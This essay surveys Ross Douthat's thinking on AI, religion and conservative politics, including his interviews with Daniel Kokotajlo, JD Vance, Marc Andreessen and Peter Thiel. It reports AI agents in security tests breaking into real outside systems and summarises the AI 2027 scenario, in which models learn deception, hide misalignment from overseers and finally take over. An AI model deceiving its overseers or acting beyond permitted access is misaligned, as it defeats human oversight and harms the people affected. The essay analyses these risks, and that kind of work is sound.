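# Ross Douthat on artificial intelligence, religion and the human future

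## Who Ross Douthat is and how conservatives disagree about AI

Ross Douthat is a conservative American writer and a Catholic who spent seventeen years as an opinion columnist at The New York Times. In 2025 he began hosting *Interesting Times*, a Times podcast of long interviews that first focused on the people and ideas of the new American right and soon expanded to artificial intelligence. He left the paper in the summer of 2026. CBS announced on 28 July that he would become a correspondent for its television news magazine (CBS News, *"60 Minutes" announces new correspondents and contributors*), and his last Times column ran on 8 August. Katz (2026) reported in *Ross Douthat Joins The Free Press as Weekly Columnist* that he began a weekly column in October at The Free Press, an online publication founded by Bari Weiss, who is now editor-in-chief of CBS News.

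Douthat asks fellow conservatives to judge AI by its effects on people as well as its contribution to national power. He came to the subject with a settled view about technology and another about God, and AI has affected those views very differently.

### Decadence and belief

Douthat set out his view of technology in *The Decadent Society* (2020). He uses "decadence" to mean the condition of a rich society that is stagnant and repetitive and has few children. He argued that invention had slowed since the decades that ended with the moon landing. Computers and phones were the main exception, but he thought they had changed how people amuse themselves more than how they live. On that view, a new technology is unlikely to upend work and thought within a few years.

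Six years later Douthat told television viewers that an AI system had taken 88 hours to solve a mathematical problem that had defeated people for almost a century, which is hard to call stagnation. The rest of the thesis holds up better, because a society can keep repeating itself and having few children while its machines improve very fast. Machines that supply endless entertainment and company might even speed up both trends. Douthat's later essay on the digital "bottleneck", his word for a period that kills off customs and peoples that do not deliberately preserve themselves, argues along similar lines.

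The other settled view is the case for religion in *Believe* (2025). *The Douthat Decade*, a tribute in the conservative religious journal First Things, says he advises fellow believers to stop telling people that churchgoers live longer or feel less lonely, and to argue instead that God's existence is plausible and atheism a stretch. Douthat has long cited human consciousness as evidence, along with the order of the cosmos, the moral sense and reports of supernatural experience. This matters for AI because someone who thinks the mind is more than the workings of a brain has a reason that a strict materialist lacks to doubt that a machine that talks like a person is one.

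### Superintelligence and misalignment

Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. Douthat's *Fear of an A.I. Pundit* introduced both worries to Times readers through a fable from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A tribe of sparrows decides to raise an owl that will build nests and keep watch for predators. Only one bird, the fretful Scronkfinkle, suggests thinking about how to tame an owl before bringing one home. The owl's strength makes it useful, but also makes a mistake about its aims dangerous.

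An AI can be misaligned without being superintelligent or malicious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four security tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly.

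Douthat's (2025) newsletter *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* describes two possible outcomes of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research soon produces superintelligence. Either people make superintelligence serve them, and every aspect of society changes anyway, or it escapes their control. Engineers tend to regard the first outcome as success. For a conservative, it brings a second set of problems, since a perfectly obedient machine could still take people's jobs and draw them away from church.

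### Three camps on the American right

For a few months in 2025 the right seemed to have a common position on technology. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, John Ehrett (2026) describes a February 2025 talk in which Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that technology companies and defenders of the family were natural partners. She said technology would let parents work from home, make education cheaper and spread wholesome material online. Ehrett thinks the alliance ended within a year, and was bound to, because the two sides hold rival ideas of what a human person is. They had been able to avoid that subject in other disputes, but not once the push to build AI as fast as possible began.

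Boyle's side of that bargain is the tech right, the investors and founders, including Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, who joined or funded the American right and favour fast technological progress. They want AI for growth, discovery and American strength, and they most fear that government or a frightened public will stop it. The position does not depend on loyalty to Donald Trump. Corbin Barthold dislikes the president but still warns, in *Tech Progress in Weimar America*, that a Republican turn against AI would be an act of "deep societal self-harm". In 2020 Douthat would have recognised the worry about stagnation, since he had written a book about it.

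The populist right is the nationalist, anti-elite wing of Trump's coalition. Its best-known voice on AI is Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, whom Douthat interviewed in 2025. Populists want the gains from AI to reach American workers, and they fear technology billionaires who don't answer to voters. Some of this mood has reached The American Conservative, a magazine co-founded by the nationalist politician Pat Buchanan. There Luke Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, called the need for a political response increasingly urgent. Ten days later Andrew Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, warned readers not to let polarization keep them from thinking carefully about the technology.

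Social conservatives put family, religion and moral order first, and they mostly want AI to leave these intact. Ehrett's list of their grievances with the governing coalition also includes a new eugenics in Silicon Valley, wider access to abortion pills and the spread of online gambling. In *It's Time for Pro-Lifers to Engage the AI Revolution*, Charles Camosy (2026) urged the anti-abortion movement to make AI one of its causes after heavy defeats in the November ballot measures. Greg Conti of Princeton University went further in Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*. He expects AI to make society less free and people less virtuous, and he wants limits on human-like systems that compete with writers and artists, and an end to the pursuit of superintelligence.

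Religious conservatives do not all agree with Douthat. *AI as Liberation*, published in First Things, presents the loss of professional prestige as a gift. It suggests that people who no longer do office work may remember that they matter because God made them in his image, and that a religious awakening could follow. This optimistic view of unemployment assumes that people will devote their free time to God rather than to screens.

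Populists and social conservatives often sound alike when they attack Silicon Valley, but they want different things. An AI industry that kept Americans in well-paid work would satisfy much of the populist complaint, but not someone who objects to teenagers falling in love with chatbots. Douthat sides with the social conservatives here. His admirer in First Things faults him for seeming too relaxed about economic injustice and monopoly power, and for describing destruction as inevitable when particular companies are speeding it up.

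### "Pay More Attention to A.I."

*Pay More Attention to A.I.* (Douthat, 2026), published on 31 January, is Douthat's most direct appeal to general readers. It compares the present to the first years of the 1500s, when Europeans knew that Columbus had found something but not what. The "Indies" could have been a few islands, a gateway to China, an unknown continent or a land of marvels. The discovery might give Spain a modest trading advantage or set off the events that would bring back Christ. People at home had to rely on the reports of adventurers, who had every reason to exaggerate because they needed money for the next voyage.

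Douthat counts himself among the people at home, as "a noncoder without a tech background" who depends on explorers' testimony. Some of these witnesses expect AI to matter about as much as the internet did, which he compares to the discovery of islands like the Azores, only bigger and more profitable. Others expect a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which he compares to the discovery of whole continents and the rise and fall of empires. The most extreme expect people to merge with their machines or be killed by them, and Douthat likens them to Ponce de León looking for the Fountain of Youth.

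The middle group was right about the Americas. Their discovery changed the world but not the basic conditions of human life. Douthat doesn't find this reassuring about AI, because nobody in 1500 could have known it and nothing guarantees that AI will turn out the same way. He adds that Europe had decades, even centuries, to learn what it had found, and that AI is moving much faster.

The comparison describes the reader's predicament well but the witnesses less well. An explorer seeking a royal subsidy had no reason to report that the Indies might destroy Spain, whereas some of the gravest warnings about AI come from the people building it, whose incentives explain their promises better than their warnings.

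At the end, Douthat admits that he cannot tell readers which decisions to make, and urges them only to free part of their minds from Trump, Iran and the Epstein files. Two weeks later, in *How Fast Can A.I. Change the Workplace?*, Douthat (2026) was a little more definite about jobs. He wrote that existing models can eventually replace many of them, and that the open questions are how fast this will happen and whether human employment will change fundamentally or merely be rearranged.

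### Would a real transformation need an advocate?

In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, a reply published within days, the essayist Freddie deBoer found Douthat's request for attention to AI absurd, given that the press had covered little else for three years. He was also unimpressed by Douthat's main evidence, Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to one another about consciousness and religion. He thought the posts were language models prompting each other and producing the text one would expect.

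His central argument is that any technology which really transforms life "insists upon itself". If indoor plumbing vanished tomorrow, nobody would have to write an essay explaining its importance. He therefore takes the steady supply of essays urging people to take AI seriously as a sign that it has not transformed much. He accuses AI enthusiasts of making enormous claims and then retreating to talk of realism when challenged. For 2026, he refused to hear more predictions and asked to see what AI was doing now. He also diagnosed Douthat, a lover of Tolkien and the author of a fantasy novel, as longing for a world with more wonder in it.

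The diagnosis is entertaining, but Douthat also had some reason to go on believing that little was changing, since he had published a book saying so. The charge of retreating under pressure does not fit him well either, because he presents modest and extreme forecasts side by side and endorses none of them. The drawback is that his account can hardly turn out wrong, since the forecasts range from another internet to the end of the human age.

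The plumbing argument is the serious one, but a commenter under the essay found the flaw in it. The automobile's importance was not obvious in 1880. If people need persuading today, that shows at most that a transformation has not yet arrived, and Douthat's claim was about what is coming. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, Douthat conceded that a great change needs no promoters once it is here, but replied that it might come as a flood rather than a slowly rising sea, so some thinking in advance is worthwhile.

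The rest of 2026 went against deBoer on capability. He had asked for deeds instead of forecasts, and by mid-September they included the 88-hour solution and the break-ins at real companies. Gilmour (2026) reported in *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for independent monitoring because AI was advancing faster than its safeguards, and that his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed parts of the call. By then AI was insisting upon itself in deBoer's sense. His prediction about daily life is harder to judge. He expected people ten years from now to be grumbling as they drag the trash cans to the curb, and a solved theorem isn't evidence against that.

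### Faulting the left, then everyone

Douthat's column answering deBoer is mainly about what the left should do. He finds the left's thinking on AI scattered among environmental opposition to data centres, a habit of calling the technology useless while warning that fascists and plutocrats will use it to oppress the world, and appeals to humanism or socialism with little agenda behind them.

He then poses two questions for the left. One is whether it wants to protect human jobs, even inefficient ones, for the sake of dignity and power, or to tax the new wealth and pay everyone an income. Douthat notes that parts of Silicon Valley seem almost eager for the second option. Altman has funded a universal basic income experiment, and Musk promises a "universal high income". Douthat advises the left to ask how such a bargain would affect the balance of power between classes in the long run.

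The other problem is whether the left still believes that human beings are special. Thinkers on the left have spent decades arguing against the idea of a fixed human nature, denying the soul and free will, or describing humanity as a disease of the planet. If they are right, Douthat asks, why should anyone prefer human control to a more efficient machine? His tone is warmer here than elsewhere. Progressives who dismiss AI exasperate him, but he is grateful that they often do so in defence of human art and human selves. His argument relies on *Believe*, and a secular humanist can reply that we may value people over machines because people suffer and love, without first settling whether they have souls.

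The column's only comment on the right is a closing joke, "one question at a time". Douthat returned to his own side in his farewell to the Times, *Who are the good guys and the bad guys?* He calls Trump's populism corrupt and bullying, the old liberal establishment likely to repeat its mistakes, and the rising socialist left unfit to hold power. On AI he cannot tell friends from enemies, and does not know whether to side with the Pentagon or the AI companies, or with the China hawks or the opponents of data centres. He thinks people who consider AI a normal technology may underestimate its dangers, and that those who believe they are building a god may end up serving it. He says each choice depends on how far and how fast the technology goes.

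Writing in Commonweal, the Catholic historian Massimo Faggioli took the passage as proof that Douthat needs an enemy to decide where he stands, which Faggioli finds hard to reconcile with Catholic teaching. The criticism has some force against Douthat's seventeen years of columns, but less against this one, in which he reports that this method has stopped working.

Douthat sounded more urgent five weeks later, when he closed the season premiere of *60 Minutes* on 13 September. He mentioned the mathematical result, the break-ins and a researcher who had just quit a major AI company with a warning that the technology could wipe out humanity. Viewers need not believe that prophecy, he said, but "we may have a narrow window this year, not the next 10" to make AI safe. AV Club's *Ross Douthat gets the Andy Rooney spot in first episode* (2026) gives the same wording. He had set no date when he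 asked for attention in January, and although he now gave a deadline of months, he still did not propose what to do. Gilmour notes that on the same day Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, having said days earlier that the country would be in a very bad position if it did not "win AI".

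## The race with China: the interviews with Daniel Kokotajlo and JD Vance

Trump's warning about failing to "win AI" is a short version of the race argument, the claim that the United States cannot slow AI development because China would not slow down too. Douthat had examined that argument sixteen months earlier, in two episodes of *Interesting Times* released six days apart. In the first, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explained how a race with China could end with machines killing everyone. In the second, Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government would be able to stop.

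The forecaster was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the next few years in detail, with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. They said it was a prediction, not a recommendation. By 15 May, when he appeared in Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), Kokotajlo had already moved his own guess from 2027 to 2028, and Douthat welcomed "an extra year of human civilization".

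### From automated coding to a first strike

Kokotajlo's scenario begins with programming. AI companies are training systems to work like remote employees, who take an assignment, browse the web, write and test code, and return a result. Kokotajlo expected software engineers to be among the first to lose their jobs because the companies were concentrating on coding. He said most other jobs would be safe, and Douthat added "for 18 months". In the scenario, automated coding speeds up AI research, and the next step is to automate the research as well. Kokotajlo thought it might then take a year or less to get from systems that look much like today's to superintelligence.

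Douthat pressed Kokotajlo to explain why mass unemployment would make society richer. Kokotajlo said that each employer who replaces a worker cuts costs, and when employers everywhere do so, prices fall and output soars. Workers displaced by earlier waves of automation found new jobs, but AI could do the new jobs too. He expected protests, and expected companies and governments to buy off the protesters with handouts.

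In the scenario Kokotajlo described, competition with China pushes the government to let superintelligence transform the economy quickly. The president's superintelligent advisers say they can do it in one year if he clears away regulations, and in ten if he doesn't. Because China is in the race, he agrees and sets up special economic zones with no red tape. The military stakes also favor speed. If one country kept its superintelligence shut away while its rival used one to design factories and weapons, Kokotajlo thought the rival would be completely dominant after about a year, and might even be able to shoot down nuclear missiles. Each government would then fear a first strike and feel pressure to consider one itself. Douthat compared this to the whole Cold War squeezed into 18 months.

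Everything so far could happen with an aligned AI. Misalignment comes from training. Companies reward a system for impressive research and add some honesty training, but they cannot look inside it to check whether it is honest, so they can only correct the lies they catch. In the scenario, the systems end up with the goals that scored well in training, such as success at research and looking good, rather than the rule-following their makers wanted. In the third quarter of 2027, researchers at the leading American company find signs of deception and must choose between an easy fix and a thorough one. With the easy fix, the systems keep lying, but more skilfully. Their apparent good behaviour persuades officials to put them in charge of more and more, until they no longer need to pretend and they kill everybody. The thorough fix slows progress, and the American and Chinese systems then stay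 loyal to the people who run them, but almost nobody has a job.

The race matters most in the choice of whether to fix the AI systems thoroughly, because a thorough fix would take months that China could use to gain ground. The president, who must decide how fast to go, is also taking advice from the same systems whose honesty is in doubt.

### Douthat's objections

Douthat doubted the timeline more than the outcome. Having written about zoning fights, he pointed out that a superintelligence with a perfect factory design would still need land and supply chains, which people control. He bet that five to ten years would pass between discovering the best way to build robot plumbers and mass-producing them. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster. American car plants had switched to making bombers within a couple of years in the Second World War, and he guessed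 that superintelligent planners could convert such plants to making robots in under a year. He later gave a better answer, which doesn't depend on how fast factories can be built. Even if the change took five years, the government would spend those years believing that everything was going well, because the AI systems would be telling it so.

Douthat also questioned how much power intelligence confers. An AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency is impressive, he said, but it does not control a democracy. A robot might never be much better than a human plumber, and customers might prefer the human. He planned to keep hiring a human research assistant, though he conceded that the best models might already be better in some respects. He said he believed limits like these would dramatically slow the spread of AI among ordinary people. That seems right about kitchens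 and newspaper offices, but it is less reassuring about armies, because a general who thinks China has better drones can't keep relying on pilots out of sentiment.

Douthat did not expect governments to act in time. He said people are "really bad at regulating against problems" they have not lived through, however many papers they read about them. He suggested that anyone who wants limits on AI might therefore have to hope for a blunder that kills people and frightens everyone else into acting, and admitted that this sounded sinister. Kokotajlo agreed about human nature but said that by the time this danger has become real, it is too late. He thought the small lies that chatbots already tell are useful to scientists but won't make governments act, because nobody dies of them.

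Even if everything went well, Douthat could not see how representative democracy would survive. Power would pass to a "priestly" class of the few experts who deal with the machines, in partnership with a few officials in Washington. Kokotajlo thought it would be worse, with power belonging to whoever controlled the one to three "armies" of superintelligences, at present the companies' chief executives. A ruler with superintelligences and robots would not depend on people for wealth and soldiers, and so would lack a reason that even dictators have to treat their people tolerably. He did not think the outcome was fixed, since Americans already keep a powerful army under democratic control and could in principle do the same with AI.

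The worry about concentrated power weakens the case for racing China even if the machines are perfectly obedient. If the purpose of beating China is to keep Americans free, a victory that leaves a few executives and a president in command of everything would serve that purpose poorly.

The next day, Douthat told his newsletter readers that he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska, but he gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously. Aggressive predictions about AI, including one Kokotajlo made in 2021, had been better guides than cautious ones. Slower change would still bring milder versions of the same troubles. And many of the people running the industry believed in something like this future.

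### Vance's answer

Vance had already attended an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where, Fortune (2025) reported, scores of countries signed a pledge to make AI safe, open and trustworthy. China signed, to some surprise, but the United States did not. The pledge was a list of broad aims, so signing it committed Beijing to little.

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome just after the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV, and the episode, The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), came out on 21 May. Vance was not very worried about jobs. He said people in the 1970s had predicted that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but the machines had changed the job without eliminating it, and he expected something similar for truck drivers. Kokotajlo had explained on the same podcast six days earlier why he thought that pattern would not hold.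 Vance worried more about nearly all of AI's effects outside the economy, including teenagers' attachments to chatbots and a loss of cybersecurity that would leave nobody sure their bank account was safe.

Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and brought up the arms race as the obstacle. Vance said he did not know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI from the People's Republic of China.

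That answer leaves more room for a pause than Trump's later talk of winning. Vance did not call a pause absurd. He wanted to know what China would do, and inspections and agreements could help to settle that. But Douthat had described an AI slipping out of human control, which was largely the subject of the paper Vance had read. Vance changed the subject to how American AI compared with Chinese AI, as though Washington would still be in charge of its own.

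Vance then said that the American government "is not equipped to provide moral leadership" through the changes AI will bring, a remark also quoted in Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025). He thought the church was equipped to provide it, and he prayed that Pope Leo would take up the task. Earlier in the conversation, Douthat had suggested a modest role for such leadership. When a pope objects to a policy, a Catholic politician need not drop it, but should perhaps take ten per cent more moral care, because he has entered a zone of temptation. Vance thought that was fair. They were talking about immigration and the Iraq war, though the theory fits AI too. But Vance said he needed to know whether China had stopped training its models, and taking more moral care would not tell a president that.

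Douthat interviewed Vance again in June 2026, in *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*. A month earlier, Pope Leo had published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal teaching letter, on humanity in the age of AI, which provided some of the leadership Vance had prayed for. Neither man brought up AI. They discussed the peace deal with Iran, Vance's religious memoir and whether the administration was Christian. When Douthat pressed him on his differences with Leo over the war, Vance replied that the pope's job is to preach the Gospel and offer his opinions, while a vice president has to balance competing interests. On that view, a vice president could welcome a pope's guidance on AI and still easily overrule it.

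Vance returned to AI in September on a Christian podcast, where he said he saw "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted this tone with the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centres.

### The case for racing and the reply

The best case for racing starts from Kokotajlo's own premises. If a country that holds back for a year ends up defenceless, a unilateral pause is an irreversible gamble, and a Chinese promise to pause is worth little unless someone can check it. The nature of the Chinese government makes losing the race more dangerous. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Joe Biden, discussed the danger of Chinese dominance of the global "AI stack", the technology from chips to models, on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. A hawk can add that Chinese engineers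 are as likely as American ones to lose control of their machines, so an American pause would not remove that danger.

The reply is that a country gains from coming first only if it controls what it has built. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing each believe that their AI is working for them, and one or both are wrong. If the race ends in misaligned AI, neither country wins. Kokotajlo later extended this argument by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up. He argued that a superintelligence might turn on its owner and would be very useful in a domestic struggle for power, whereas a nuclear bomb is extremely unlikely to go off on its owner and a president cannot easily use one to become a dictator at home.

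Much then depends on the probability of losing control of AI, which nobody knows. If fast development carried a one in a hundred chance of this, a hawk could reasonably prefer that risk to Chinese supremacy. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on us, and at those odds winning the race is worth very little.

Douthat has not rejected the race argument. He told Kokotajlo it was reasonable to expect that an arms race would very quickly bring fears of a first strike, and he raised his doubt about Washington's ability to pause as a question. He does assert that factories take time, that people will adopt AI slowly and that governments act late, but none of this implies that America should slow down if China does not.

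In May 2026 Douthat aired a different criticism in the Interesting Times episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026). His guest, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, finds it hard to speak of a race because the two countries want such different things from AI. Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggests on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that success may depend less on building the smartest model first than on using AI across the economy. If they are right, a pause at the frontier would set the United States back less than Vance feared. This argument is weaker if superintelligence is close, because a machine that could disable a nuclear arsenal would matter even before it was widely adopted.

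### Pausing or pacing

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. But in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They relied on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. All of these forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

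Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. They also warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself. That weakens the argument for racing even if the goal is to stay ahead of China, because America would gain no lasting lead if China could copy its results.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published their design for an agreement in July, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government regulates its own companies and can verify what the other is doing. Rodriguez and Cox explain why Kokotajlo and his colleagues think this is feasible. About 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, and a secret project running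 on smuggled chips could not keep up. AI companies would publish how they train their models. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before.

In principle, that addresses the worry Vance raised in Rome. The authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

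Kokotajlo has since reconsidered whether a deal with China should come before American rules. He told Lawfare in August that he thinks it is more realistic for the United States to act first, and that a deal becomes more likely once it has a good version of the rules in force. China hawks insist that America can do nothing at home until Beijing commits itself. Kokotajlo also argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing one slows the other. If he is right, Vance overestimated how far China could get ahead during an American pause, though the American lead would still shrink.

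Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay behind his September call for monitoring, he also asked companies to improve their models more slowly. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, perhaps with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to cooperate with China on safety and keep export controls on it. He accepts the main premise of the race argument but doesn't think it requires full speed.

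David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the company was seeking rules to serve its own interests, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative National Review, said that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some people outside the right also suspect his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. The possibility that a limit on the pace of AI development would suit the leading company is a good reason to have someone other than Amodei write it, but it is a weak argument against having a limit at all.

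### After the break-ins

The summer of 2026 tested Douthat's claim that governments regulate only after a disaster. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) put the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700. Late that month, more than a thousand AI company employees signed a petition for government help in slowing AI development and coordinating with other countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he found the petition very encouraging. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. The White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China. Amodei writes that it also issued an accord advocating measures like his embedded evaluators.

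People in industry and government were acting even though nobody had died, which counts against Douthat's rule. But the companies' commitments were voluntary, and Amodei was still asking Congress for a law at the end of November, so the rule has held up so far for Congress. Amodei (2026) had made a similar point in June, before the break-ins, recalling in *Policy on the AI Exponential* how hard it had been to persuade policymakers while AI looked like one more consumer app. It is also difficult to tell how much the incidents changed, because the first reason Amodei gave in September for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

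Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies could not learn from accidents like the one at Hugging Face and fix problems as they went. He answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A capable, misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its misalignment for as long as it needed to. Regulators who wait for accidents can learn from agents that get caught, but they would learn nothing from such a system until it stopped hiding.

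## Machines as successors to humanity: Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and consciousness

Kokotajlo fears that machines will replace humanity against their makers' wishes. Since early 2025 Douthat has also worried about makers who would not mind that outcome. He described this worry in a newsletter about two interviews he recorded around Trump's second inauguration, and it later led him to ask whether a machine could be conscious.

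### Andreessen, Bannon and the "Golden Path"

The New York Times' *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (2025) is an interview with Marc Andreessen that went out on 17 January on *Matter of Opinion*, the Times podcast on which Douthat appeared before he had his own. Andreessen's complaint about AI policy was about who would be allowed to build the technology. In a passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, he described visiting Washington with his business partner in May 2024. He said senior White House staff told them that the government would leave AI to two or three large companies under its direct control, and that there would be no start-ups. The two investors objected that open-source AI is only mathematics and code. By Andreessen's account, the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of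 physics during the Cold War and could do it again.

Douthat pointed out that Biden's people would have described their aims differently, as having America lead the world in AI while keeping dangerous technology from its enemies. Andreessen laughed and said that would have been great compared with what his industry got. He had watched regulators go after cryptocurrency companies, and he said the threat of similar treatment for AI drew him into politics.

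Only Andreessen's side of the meeting is public. TechCrunch (2024), reporting an earlier telling of the story, noted that nobody knows how the others in the room would recall it, and that Biden's public measures on AI were much milder. The meeting may have hardened Andreessen's opposition to AI regulation, but it cannot have caused it, because he had already published a manifesto against such regulation in June 2023. His firm had also invested in several AI start-ups.

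Two weeks later Douthat interviewed Steve Bannon, and *Does Humanity Have a Future in the Virtual and AI Age?* compares him with Andreessen. Douthat thought Trump's coalition agreed on the surface about wokeness, deportations and the federal bureaucracy, but disagreed profoundly underneath. Andreessen saw the alliance with Trump as freeing Silicon Valley from progressive ideology and regulators. Bannon thought an unrestrained Silicon Valley would revive the globalism that Trump had run against in 2016, and might lead to the elite turning themselves into cyborgs while machines made everyone else obsolete. Andreessen declined an invitation to quarrel with other factions of the right, while Bannon arrived eager to fight the "oligarchs". Douthat took the contrast as a sign of which man felt more secure about his influence in the White House.

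Douthat wrote that Bannon's warnings might sound paranoid but were close to what many very smart people in Silicon Valley confidently expect. He suspected that those people were wrong because of a "deep misunderstanding about consciousness" at the heart of much AI work. He did not publish an argument for this suspicion until fifteen months later.

He still hoped that the two sides of the coalition could be reconciled. He argued that digital life is making ordinary human ways seem obsolete, and that so far it has damaged marriage, friendship and childbearing more than jobs. He suspected that birth rates are falling around the world partly because people sense that normal life no longer matters. But he thought that shutting technology out works only if a community does it as completely as the Amish. He expected social-democratic Europe, nationalist Hungary and Poland, and his own New England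 to dwindle. He borrowed the phrase "Golden Path" from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels to describe a narrow way between extinction and stagnation, on which people accept digital technology but tame it.

Almost anyone, including Andreessen, could agree with that, because Douthat offers no test for telling a tamed technology from an untamed one. Extinction is also a worse danger than stagnation, since a stagnant society can still recover.

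### Peter Thiel hesitates

Douthat took up the subject again in May 2025, when he asked Kokotajlo what the leaders of AI research expect to happen to humanity. Kokotajlo answered that they definitely expect machines to supersede humanity. Douthat brought up "The Merge", a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman imagined people joining with their machines. Kokotajlo said that idea was not particularly common, but that a milder version, in which superintelligences run everything while people sip margaritas, was common. Douthat had the impression that some in the industry go further and think it "speciesist" to care too much whether humans survive, so long as their machines colonise the galaxy. Kokotajlo agreed that some do, but gave no names or numbers.

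Six weeks later, Douthat put the question directly to Peter Thiel, one of the most powerful men on the tech right. Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which makes data software for armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. He was an early backer of Facebook and JD Vance. Their conversation, *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, came out on 26 June 2025.

Douthat's conversation with Thiel began with stagnation, an idea Douthat had partly taken from Thiel for his own book on decadence. Thiel dated the slowdown to about 1970, after two centuries in which ships, trains, cars and planes had kept getting faster, and complained that medicine had made no headway against dementia in forty or fifty years. He wanted society to take many more risks.

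Thiel thought AI was real progress but probably not enough to end the stagnation. He compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, which created some great companies and perhaps added a percentage point a year to economic growth for ten or fifteen years. After the events of 2026, he seems to have underestimated what AI can do, but he may still be right about growth, because his doubt does not depend on how intelligent the machines become. He thinks Silicon Valley overrates intelligence. He argued that if society already fails to make good use of its most intelligent people, something other than a lack of intelligence is holding it back. He still preferred having AI to not having it, because he saw so little progress elsewhere.

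Douthat then turned to transhumanism, the aim of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. He said many people in AI seemed to want a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and he supposed that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. When Thiel did not answer, Douthat remarked on the "long hesitation", and Thiel said the question contained many others. Asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, and immediately added that he also wanted to solve humanity's problems radically.

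The pause became the best-known moment of the interview, but it is easy to overinterpret. Thiel's explanation suggests that he was wondering what would count as survival. He described an ideal in which a natural body becomes an immortal one, and complained that existing attempts to transform the body change pathetically little. Someone with that ideal can want every living person to survive and still be unsure whether they would still be the human race. But this is what worries Douthat, who thinks the limits Thiel wants to remove are part of what makes us human.

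Thiel claimed that Christianity was on his side. He objected that transhumanists lack ambition because they want to transform only the body, whereas Christianity promises to transform the soul as well. Douthat replied that Christians expect a perfected body and soul through God's grace, and that a person who tries to get there alone with a lot of machines is likely to end up as a character in a dystopia. Thiel answered that the word "nature" never appears in the Old Testament, and that he understood the biblical religions to be about overcoming nature with God's help. Douthat pointed out that most of the people trying to build a machine god do not think they are getting God's help.

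Douthat and Thiel both accept that Christians may use medicine against disease, so they disagree about where healing ends. Thiel can fairly say that nobody has drawn the line, and that a drug that cured dementia would already defeat something natural. But Douthat objects to the motive, the hope of making salvation unnecessary. His objection does not need an exact line, because a person can have that hope at any level of technology.

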